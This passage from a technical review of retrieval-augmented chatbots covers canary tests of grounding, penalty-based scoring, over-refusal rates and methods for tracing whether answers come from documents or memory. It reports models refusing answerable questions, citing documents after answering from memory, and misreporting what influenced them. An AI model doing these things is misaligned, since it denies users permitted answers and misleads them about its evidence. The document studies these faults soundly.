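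CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers to these questions and Gemini gave 70, nearly all with retrieved sources attached. In those cases the search returned something, but retrieval may still have failed, because the sources may not have contained the answer. Checking this requires reading the retrieved text. Do Rosario and colleagues did so in pilot runs of CustomGPT.ai and found that the text contained the answer in a third of its failures.

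#### How far to trust the result

Eighteen questions are very few, and asking each one three times adds little, since the products mostly behaved the same way each time. By the researchers' count, the difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai is four questions versus three, which could easily be chance. The contrast with Gemini is far too large to be chance. The description also leaves it somewhat unclear whether the researchers searched all 1,000 documents for each missing answer or only the one collected for that question. If another document held the answer, some of the answers counted as "violations" were supported by the documents.

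The products also received different prompts. OpenAI's and Google's were instructed to answer from the documents and given a set phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's was not, because its platform does not accept such a message with each request. Gemini answered the canaries despite the instruction. CustomGPT.ai declined most often without it, though instructions built into its product may have had the same effect. Google's system also ran a Flash model rather than the more capable Pro model.

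The researchers' employer sells one of the three products, a clear conflict of interest. They disclose it and have released the logs, and the employer's product came last on their main score.

Tests of other systems also found answers that were true but not grounded in the documents. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. On HotpotQA, a standard agentic system then declined 66% of the questions, answered 18% correctly and answered 16% wrongly. More than half of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 36% and 43% on the other two datasets.

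### When guessing pays

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing, because even an unlikely guess has some chance of earning a point and an abstention has none. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

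A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and an abstention earns 0. If the system is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), and it pays only if this is at least zero:

$$p - k(1-p) \ge 0 \iff p(1+k) \ge k \iff p \ge \frac{k}{k+1}$$

When *k* = 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, so the threshold is zero and every guess is worthwhile. Do Rosario and colleagues chose *k* = 4, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

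They also deducted 4 points for any answer to a canary, even a correct one. So, strictly, *p* has to be the probability that the answer is both correct and in the collection. A system that assigns a 99% probability to a fact from memory should still decline to answer if it assigns a low probability to the documents containing that fact.

OpenAI scored 0.862, Gemini 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai 0.767. If correct canary answers had earned a point, Gemini would have scored about 0.848 and OpenAI 0.872, so most of the gap between them comes from the decision to judge canaries by grounding instead of truth. OpenAI came first at every penalty size tested, but the order of the other two depended on the penalty. Gemini beat CustomGPT.ai 0.916 to 0.840 with *k* = 1 and lost 0.588 to 0.645 with *k* = 9.

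Do Rosario and colleagues did not tell the products about the penalty, so the scores reflect how they behave by default. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They tested a simple remedy on four frontier models, using 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score with a one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the prompt stated the rule and told the models to give their best guess if errors carried no penalty, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at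 every penalty tested.

### The cost of declining

A system can avoid every hallucination by refusing every question, so a low violation rate means little without the number of answerable questions that the system refused. CustomGPT.ai refused questions that its collection could answer in 289 trials, which is about 87% of all its refusals and roughly one in ten of its answerable trials. OpenAI's product declined about 2% of its answerable trials and nearly as many canaries as CustomGPT.ai did, so a system can be cautious on canaries without refusing this many answerable questions.

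Some models are far more cautious. In *RefusalBench* by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable ones. The researchers had added small flaws to many of these answerable questions and expected a competent model to answer them anyway. Training a model to abstain can also make it refuse questions it could answer. Thakur and colleagues found that a small Qwen model correctly abstained in 35.7% of cases and a version trained for abstention in 89.3%, but the trained version attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

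Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would also lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases, sometimes because they remembered a missing fact and sometimes because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. They therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, and had the model decline only when the two together suggested an error. Among the questions the model still answered, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. The method is sensible if the aim is truth, but by design it allows confident answers that the documents don't support.

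The penalty rule can also deduct points for refusals, perhaps because the customer then has to write to the shop's staff. If each refusal loses *r* points, the system should answer when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) ≥ −*r*, which lowers the threshold to (*k* − *r*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4 and *r* = 1, the threshold falls from 80% confidence to 60%.

Some developers go further and train models to fill gaps from memory. *ERA* (2026) describes a method for cases in which the model knows the answer but retrieval fails. It trains the model to give the correct answer and treats "I don't know" as a mistake. In the canary study, a correct answer from memory would have lost 4 points. The *ERA* rule seems better for a general encyclopedia assistant, but the canary study's rule seems better for the question about Malta, because only the shop knows where it delivers.

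## Supported by a document versus derived from it

Suppose the web shop's chatbot tells a customer to return the laptop in its original box. The help page supports this, but the chatbot may not have taken it from there. Many shops have this rule, so a model that saw hundreds of return policies in training could have written the same sentence without using the page.

Support depends only on the two texts. *Reliance*, the causal contribution of a source, context or memory, to what the model wrote, depends on how the answer came about. All four combinations are possible:

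| | Taken from the help page | Recalled from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the page | "You have 21 days to return it" | "You need the original box", recalled from other shops' terms |
| Not supported by the page | "You have 21 days from the day you ordered it", a misreading of "delivery" | "EU law gives online buyers at least 14 days" |

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which looks for sources that caused it. A developer might want both in a case like the misread delivery date. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that a corroborative method may find nothing for such a claim, because no source supports it, while a contributive method would lead to the sentence that the model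 misread.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Readers tend to take a citation as evidence of both support and origin. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, build both into their definition. Let *A* be the set of retrieved documents, *a* a cited document and *s* the statement that cites it:

$$(s, a) \text{ is faithful} \iff a \in A \;\land\; a \text{ supports } s \;\land\; a \text{ causally affected } s$$

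A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* only if the document also helped to produce the statement. An answer, however, is faithful as long as the documents support it, so a faithful answer can contain unfaithful citations.

Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for a model that answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents. The first states that Berlin is the capital, and the second that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the first document is faithful if the model took its answer from it. If the model answered from memory and then found the document, the citation looks identical and is still correct, but it is post-rationalized. The nightlife citation is post-rationalized and also wrong, because the model picked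 that document only because it contains the word "Berlin".

### What "up to 57%" measures

Since the output alone can't settle the matter, Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding irrelevant material changes a citation when the answer stays the same. It should not if citations are faithful. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, and gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short statement that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again.

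| Document that received the words | Questions | Cited for the statement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the old statement. So "up to 57%" means that in up to 57% of those cases, the model cited a relevant document after the researchers had pasted the statement into it. Over all 702 questions in that group, the rate would be 36% to 40%. Neither figure is a share of the citations the model writes when its documents are unaltered. But the paper's abstract makes it easy to read the 57% that way, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies it to citations in "current attributed RAG systems" generally.

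Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also added a control that the original lacked, the rate at which the model cites the document without the planted words. For relevant but uncited documents, this rate is zero, because removing the words restores the original input, and this model always gives the same answer to the same input. The control matters a great deal for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere. If any citation in the answer counts, the model cited 79% to 90% of these documents after planting, but it had cited 100% of them before.

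The main version of the test involved planting four words in a relevant but uncited document. The citation moved to that document for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia, and only 2.9% on RAGTruth's questions, which come with web passages. These rates include claims that the new answer did not repeat. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better, and one did slightly worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising because their training did not reward citing the right passage.

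In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about the actor. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in its context.

This is good evidence that the model chose its citation by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answer came from memory, because the model could have read the article and then cited carelessly. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which the model cites the doctored passage because it now contains the claim's words and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages.

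In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B and found that a major factor in whether it added a citation was whether the question and the document named the same thing, such as Uganda. They suggest that citing can run in parallel to answering. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this implies.

### When memory and the document are each enough

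Testing the causal condition directly means changing the documents and seeing what happens to the answer. The main methods answer different questions:

| Method | What the researcher changes | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes a document | Whether the answer needed that document |
| Graded attribution | Removes many random sets of sentences | How much each sentence raises the answer's probability |
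| Replacement | Puts a false fact in place of the true one | Which source prevails in a conflict |

*The Deterministic Horizon* expresses deletion as a score for a document *d* and a claim *c*:

$$\text{CAS}(d, c) = \Pr(c \mid d \text{ present}) - \Pr(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

Suppose a model answers "Berlin" with a probability of 0.99 when it has the document about the capital and 0.98 when it doesn't. The score is the difference, 0.01, even though the model may well have taken the answer from the document. The model would have answered from memory if the document had been missing, but that doesn't show that it used memory when the document was present. Deletion can detect a source only when the model needs it to produce the answer, and here either source was enough.

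One response is to define reliance as necessity. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that trust depends on whether the output would change if the cited document were unavailable. This makes the causal condition testable, but it has the odd consequence that no citation for a well-known fact could be faithful, even if the model had copied the sentence word for word.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared attribution scores before and after training, with some of the same texts in the context. With three of the four methods they tested, the scores shifted downwards once the models had learned the material. A low score could therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows what it contains.

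They also tried to use the scores to tell passages from the training collection apart from unfamiliar ones. The best method got 52% right, not much better than chance. Even a perfect result would not have shown whether the model used its memory or the supplied document, because a passage from the training collection was available in both. The label records only that the passage was in the training collection.

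#### Graded attribution

The context can also contain the same fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found a second copy of the relevant fact for 30 of 145 annotated questions about long documents. If the shop has two help pages with the 21-day period, deleting either one doesn't change the answer, because the other still states the period.

ContextCite handles this better because it removes many sentences at once. It picks random subsets of the sentences in the context and computes the probability *f*(*v*) that the model would write the same answer from each subset. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

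$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is kept and 0 if it is removed, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The method favours solutions in which most weights are zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 rounds of random removal were enough to estimate the weights for a context of 98 sentences.

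Suppose the left side is 4 when at least one of the two help pages remains and 0 when both are gone. Removing one page at a time gives each a score of 0. In the random subsets, the value is always 4 when a given page stays. When that page goes, the value is 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2. Each page therefore gets a weight of about 4 − 2 = 2. (ContextCite's preference for zeros would lower this a little.)

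This method, too, fails when the model can answer from memory. If the model also knew the period from training, the value would stay near 4 in every subset and both pages would score close to zero, because removing the pages doesn't remove what the model has learned. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say their method would show a lack of attribution when a model has answered from memory, but an answer without attribution didn't necessarily come from memory.

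Other methods give different credit to duplicates. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) credits a passage only for what the rest of the context can't supply, so two identical pages would each get little credit. *Jevidence* (2026) describes a method that finds the evidence people have marked in a document even when the model didn't need it. This helps a reader who wants to know where to look, but it measures something closer to support than to reliance.

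Deleting a document can also have effects that have little to do with evidence. *ProvenAI* (2026) tested an answer to the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The answer was correct and cited exactly the two documents that contained the evidence. The researchers then deleted each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Deleting one of the cited documents had only a weak effect, while deleting any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. Because a change in the citations alone was enough to count, this doesn't mean that those seven documents helped determine the nationality.

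### Replacing the fact

Replacing a fact in the document, for example by naming Munich as Germany's capital, makes the document disagree with the model's memory, so the model can't follow both. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method to classify claims by origin. They replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked again. They counted a claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

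In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory by this standard. The edits have to be thorough. In an early version, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still get the year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates.

The classification is doubtful because it depends on how far the replacement is from the original. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims were classified as coming from memory when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when they moved them by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% by 120 to 200 years. But the model had written its original answers before anyone edited the passages, so the origin of those answers can't depend on the size of the edit. The researchers were measuring how readily the model accepts a false date, as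 the experiments on conflicting sources did.

The test can be wrong in either direction. A model may have read "Berlin" in the document and still reject "Munich" as absurd, so the test would wrongly attribute the original answer to memory. Or it may have recalled "Berlin" and used the document only once it contained something surprising, so the test would wrongly attribute the original answer to the document. The second error could be common. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any documents for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of those. The test doesn't show where those 191 original answers came from.

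Replacement and deletion also give different results in practice. Removing one passage at a time was only slightly to moderately better than chance at finding the claims that replacement had traced to memory, and ContextCite was no better than chance on the one model tested. Abbas and colleagues explain that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer, while replacing a fact makes the model choose between answers. This explanation seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that deletion is the worse measure of a claim's origin, because the labels came from replacement.

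They also found that automatic support checkers could not pick out the claims that came from memory. They argue that no such checker could, because the model chooses a citation that agrees with what it has written. The argument is sound for ordinary documents, since a claim supported by its cited passage will pass a support check wherever the claim came from. But their experiment doesn't demonstrate this. The edits had removed the original number from every passage, so each claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited. The checkers failed at checking support, because they missed a mismatch of numbers that a careful reader would have noticed.

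### Asking the model

Telling whether an answer was derived from a document would be simpler if models could accurately report what they had relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with user suggestions instead of documents. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in four tries without it. Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

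Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on the results of such tests, which raised their average accuracy to between 85% and 90% across influential and non-influential suggestions, where guessing gives 50%. But the models learned to report the outcome of a deletion test. Zhou and colleagues note that information counts as having no influence if it merely reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, so a model trained this way would report no reliance on the document about Berlin.

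In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave models a document, asked them for the capital of France, and then asked where the answer had come from. The models always answered "Paris". They named the document as their source when it stated the capital of France, and their own knowledge when it was about Canada. But a model that always recalled "Paris" from memory and only checked whether the document contained it would give the same reports. The paper leaves open whether the models used the document to answer or only detected that it contained the answer.

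### Whether memory is a fault when the claim is supported

Van Dort and Heuss argue that unfaithful citations create misplaced trust. In their example, a medical system recalls a drug interaction from training and cites a document that happens to confirm it. A reader who sees the citation may conclude that the system works by consulting the literature, and trust its next answer for that reason. The presence of a citation also doesn't help the reader tell whether a claim came from memory or from a document. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims attributed to memory had a citation, about the same as the claims attributed to documents. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the legal version of the problem, in which a model names a real authority and describes it accurately but does not base its verdict on it.

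A document can support a claim that the model did not derive from it, because the reader can open the document and check. If it states that two drugs interact, it is evidence that they do, however the model came to write the sentence. People also write from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and others generally accept this if the reference supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues contend that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it did not produce the claim. This seems wrong, because an answer that the model would have given without the document is, if anything, independent agreement with it. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about users' suggestions, arguing that a model's agreement corroborates the user only if the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

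A correct citation can mislead when the retrieved documents disagree. If one of the shop's pages gives 21 days and another gives 30, a model that has already arrived at 30 can cite the second page because it agrees. The customer opens that page, finds the claim there and has no reason to look for the other, so they get a false impression of the evidence.

Memory also causes trouble when a document changes. If the chatbot recalls the box rule from other shops' terms, it may keep stating the rule after the shop corrects its help page, even though every support check would have passed while the old text was there. The shop can test for this without knowing where the original answer came from. It can edit a copy of the page, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes to match. Replacing the text is a poor test of the answer's origin, but it directly tests whether the chatbot will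 keep up with the shop's documents, provided that the edits resemble changes the shop might really make.

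## Measuring reliance on context and memory inside the model

Editing a copy of the help page shows whether the chatbot will follow a change, but the shop would have to repeat the test for every fact it cares about. Some researchers instead use the model's internal computations to try to measure how much the retrieved context and the model's memory each contribute to a word. They treat high memory use with low context use as a warning of hallucination.

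These methods do better than chance on several datasets, but it is much less clear that they measure memory. Part of their success comes from telling one kind of task from another, and the "memory" scores may partly reflect how late or how uncertainly a model settles on a word.

### The parts of the model

A model such as Llama-2-7B processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*.

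Two kinds of component add information to each token's hidden state. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the retrieved documents. *Feed-forward layers* work on one token's hidden state at a time, and earlier research found that they store much of what the model learned in training. The division between heads for context and feed-forward layers for memory is only rough, because feed-forward layers also process what the heads have just brought in from the documents.

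After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion after an earlier layer to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there.

### ReDeEP

The best-known method comes from *ReDeEP* by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), who give each answer two scores and subtract one from the other.

The *external context score* starts with the attention heads. When the model writes token *n*, head *h* in layer *l* gives each token of the retrieved context a weight. ReDeEP takes the 10% of context tokens with the highest weights and averages their hidden states from the last layer, *L*, to get a vector **e**. The score is the cosine similarity between **e** and the hidden state of the new token:

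$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h} = \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{x}_n^L}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{x}_n^L \rVert}$$

It is high if the new token resembles the part of the document that the head attended to.

The *parametric knowledge score* uses the logit lens twice, just before and just after the feed-forward part of a layer. It measures how much the predicted probabilities change:

$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l} = \text{JSD}\left(q(\mathbf{x}_n^{\text{mid},l}) \,\Vert\, q(\mathbf{x}_n^{l})\right)$$

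Here *q* stands for the logit lens's predictions, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. Sun and colleagues interpret the change as knowledge the layer has added from memory.

For an answer **r**, ReDeEP adds up the parametric scores over a chosen set of layers *F*, subtracts the context scores over a chosen set of heads *A*, and averages over the tokens:

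$$\mathcal{H}(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{r}|} \sum_{t \in \mathbf{r}} \left( \alpha \sum_{l \in F} \mathcal{P}_t^{l} - \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} \mathcal{E}_t^{l,h} \right)$$

Because the weights α and β are positive, an answer is more likely to be labelled "hallucinated" when the model appears to rely more on memory or less on context.

#### What the scores found

Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, whose labels record whether the source supports an answer. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The later layers had higher parametric scores on hallucinated answers.

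To look for a causal link, the researchers disturbed parts of the model and measured how much this lowered the probability of a set of truthful answers. In one test, they replaced the attention of 32 "copying heads", which tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to, with random noise. In another, they multiplied the output of five later feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability more than the same treatment of nearby heads or layers, which is good evidence that the copying heads and the five layers matter for writing truthful answers. But multiplying a layer's output by ten could ruin an answer in many ways, and the test did not check whether recalled facts had replaced facts from the documents.

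A gentler intervention by Sun and colleagues is more convincing. When the hallucination score passed a threshold, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the selected feed-forward layers. This reduced hallucinations somewhat, as judged by GPT-4o.

When context scores are low, the model has usually attended to the relevant passage but seems to have lost or misused the information afterwards. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases that Sun and colleagues examined, the attention heads had attended to the right information, again by GPT-4o's judgment.

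#### How well it detects hallucinations

The usual measure for these detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth, ReDeEP scored 0.746 and the best competing method, RAGAS, scored 0.729. RAGAS uses GPT-4o mini to check each statement against the documents. The lead was larger on Dolly, a smaller collection with accurate documents, where ReDeEP scored 0.795 and the best competitor scored 0.711.

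Those results come from a second version of ReDeEP that works on passages instead of tokens. For each passage of the answer, it finds the document passage that an attention head attends to most, then uses a separate embedding model to measure how similar the two are. The context score therefore depends partly on text similarity, which can't establish where a passage came from.

On the same Llama-2-7B answers, the context score alone scored 0.710 and the parametric score alone scored 0.618. The context score was stronger for all three models tested on RAGTruth, though the parametric score was stronger in some of the Dolly tests.

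### Recognizing the task

RAGTruth mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its restaurant overviews, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested how well a detector could score by exploiting these differences alone. Their detector labels every restaurant overview as hallucinated and everything else as faithful, without using the answer. Its AUC was 0.712, close to ReDeEP's 0.746.

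When they ran the token version of ReDeEP on each task separately, most of its apparent skill disappeared:

| AUC of ReDeEP (token version) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant overviews | 0.395 | 0.668 | 0.508 |
| Answers to questions | 0.636 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
| News summaries | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.559 |
| All three together | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.753 |

The combined figure is higher than any single-task figure because a detector can raise it by giving restaurant overviews higher scores in general. This doesn't help a developer whose system does only one task. On Llama-2-7B's restaurant overviews, ReDeEP did worse than guessing, so it tended to give faithful overviews higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones.

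ReDeEP's settings also transfer badly between datasets. Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads and layers, and the weight β, separately for each model and dataset. With Llama-3-8B, the token version used 3 heads and 30 layers on RAGTruth, but 1 head and 1 layer on Dolly. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied the RAGTruth settings to Dolly, the AUC was 0.50, compared with 0.62 for settings tuned on Dolly. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.52 with Llama-2-7B.

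Dubanowska and colleagues also trained simple classifiers directly on the model's hidden states. These often matched or beat ReDeEP on RAGTruth but, like ReDeEP, fell to roughly chance level on SQuAD.

### LUMINA

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) aimed to avoid choosing particular attention heads and layers. They also objected that earlier work had linked its scores to hallucination without checking that the scores reflected the use of context and memory.

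#### Real and random documents

LUMINA's context score measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when the retrieved documents are replaced with unrelated ones, while the question and the answer so far stay the same. A large change implies that the model is sensitive to what the documents contain.

Let *P* be the probabilities with the real documents and *Q* those with the random ones. LUMINA measures the distance between them with the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

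$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_{u,v} P_u P_v \, k(u,v) + \sum_{u,v} Q_u Q_v \, k(u,v) - 2 \sum_{u,v} P_u Q_v \, k(u,v)$$

The function *k*(*u*, *v*) is ½(1 + the cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings), so a switch between near-synonyms counts less than a switch between unrelated words.

#### How late the prediction settles

The internal knowledge score follows the model's eventual favourite token through the layers. With the logit lens, LUMINA finds the probability *f*ₗ of that token after each layer *l* and compares it with the final probability *p*:

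$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \left(1 - \min\{f_l / p, \, 1\}\right) l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l / H_l}$$

The numerator is large if the token's probability is still far from its final value in the later layers. In the denominator, *H*ₗ is the entropy of the predictions after layer *l*, a measure of their uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues take late changes as a sign that the model is adding information from memory.

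A token's hallucination score is λ𝓘 − (1 − λ)𝓔, usually with λ = 0.5, and an answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

#### An example with two tokens

A hypothetical model with three layers is answering the customer's question about how many days they have to return the laptop. It has only two possible next tokens, "21" and "14", whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.4. With two tokens, the context formula reduces to (*p* − *q*)² × (1 − 0.4), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the same token with real and random documents, respectively.

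Suppose the model gives "21" a probability of 0.9 with the help page and 0.2 with random pages. The context score is 0.7² × 0.6 = 0.294. Suppose also that the logit lens gives "21" a probability of 0.45 after the first layer and 0.81 after the second. These are 50% and 10% short of the final 0.9, so the numerator of the internal score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The entropies are 0.688 and 0.486, so the denominator is 1/0.688 + 2/0.486 = 5.57, and the internal score is 0.7/5.57 = 0.126. The hallucination score is 0.5 × 0.126 − 0.5 × 0.294 = −0.084.

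The table compares this with two other cases. In the second, the model ignores the page and writes "14", a figure from EU law that it learned in training, and the probability stays at 0.45 until the last layer. In the third, the model writes "21" and the probability settles as early as in the first case, but the model would probably have written "21" even without the page, because many shops in its training data had the same rule.

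| Token written | Probability with real and random pages | Context score | Internal score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21", only with the page | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.294 | 0.126 | −0.084 |
| "14", from memory | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.344 | 0.169 |
| "21", with or without the page | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.126 | 0.060 |

LUMINA correctly ranks the wrong answer as the most suspicious. But it gives the third answer a much worse score than the first, although both are the same correct word with the same support. Swapping the documents, like deleting them, can't detect that the model used a document if it would have given the same answer without it.

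#### Four tests of the scores

Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions that should hold if the scores measure what they are meant to:

1. The context score is higher with retrieved documents than without any.
2. The context score is higher for summaries than for answers to questions.
3. The internal score is higher without documents than with them.
4. The internal score is higher for restaurant overviews than for summaries.

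All four predictions held for all four models tested, with more than 65,000 tokens and *p* below 0.001 each time. The paper's conclusion that the scores are valid is too strong. A score that measured uncertainty instead of memory would also pass the third test, because a model's predictions of the next token are less certain without the documents. That test also included restaurant overviews. A model has probably never learned whether a particular small restaurant takes reservations, so without the restaurant's record it has to guess, and a higher score there is very unlikely to reflect more recall.

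The second and fourth tests compare tasks that differ in many ways besides their use of memory. They also show that LUMINA's scores vary with the task. Restaurant overviews have higher internal scores than summaries and contain far more hallucinations, so combining the tasks would make LUMINA look better for the same reason it made ReDeEP look better.

#### Detection results

The table gives AUCs for LUMINA, ReDeEP and length-normalized entropy, a much simpler measure of the model's uncertainty. HalluRAG is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and Yeh and colleagues used only the questions that the articles answer.

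| | RAGTruth: LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy | HalluRAG: LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

LUMINA beat ReDeEP in six of seven comparisons, using the same λ for every model and dataset. The large gains on HalluRAG are less certain than they look, because the published precision and recall figures are consistent with a test set of only 79 answers per model, with 20, 12 and 10 hallucinations for the three models. The gains on RAGTruth are modest, and the AUCs combine all three tasks. Yeh and colleagues, who developed LUMINA, recommend evaluating each task separately because LUMINA tends to give summaries low hallucination scores even when they contradict the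 source.

Yeh and colleagues tested imperfect documents by removing up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved documents and mixing the same share of real sentences into the random documents. Performance stayed fairly stable for three of the four models but dropped considerably for Llama-2-13B.

### Reading one model's answer with another

Internal scores require access to a model's weights, which the developers of leading commercial models don't release. Researchers can instead feed the finished answer to an open model and compute the scores there. Yeh and colleagues found that this often works. On Llama-3-8B's answers, LUMINA did about as well with Llama-2-7B's internal states as with Llama-3-8B's own, or better. Newer models such as Qwen3-4B also worked well for computing the scores.

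Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, extended this work to Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model. They used questions about companies' financial reports, computed ReDeEP's two scores for each sentence of an answer, and trained a classifier on 341 of the resulting 476 values. Hallucinated answers again had lower context scores and, in the later layers, higher parametric scores, which confirmed part of the earlier pattern. But they found no link between the context scores and copying heads, which were central to ReDeEP's explanation of Llama's behaviour.

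On answers by GPT-4.1 mini, the classifier reached an F1 of 75.4%. This was close to the 76.9% that GPT-5 reached when asked only whether the document supported the answer. The classifier flagged many answers, which let it find 94% of the hallucinations, but 37% of its warnings were false. On Qwen's own answers, the classifier's F1 was 74.7% and GPT-5's was 84.4%. The labels came from another detector and from language models acting as judges, so these figures measure agreement with other programs.

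These results are useful to a developer who wants a detector that takes little compute, but they raise a problem for the theory behind it. Qwen's hidden states reflect how Qwen processes GPT-4.1 mini's answer alongside the document, not how GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. If such scores work about as well on another model's text, they are probably measuring whether the document supports the answer, which can be judged without knowing what the other model relied on. In that case, the relevant comparison is with simpler ways of checking support. Chen and colleagues found on several benchmarks, including TRIVIA+, that asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive with specialized detectors.

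### The answer's own earlier text

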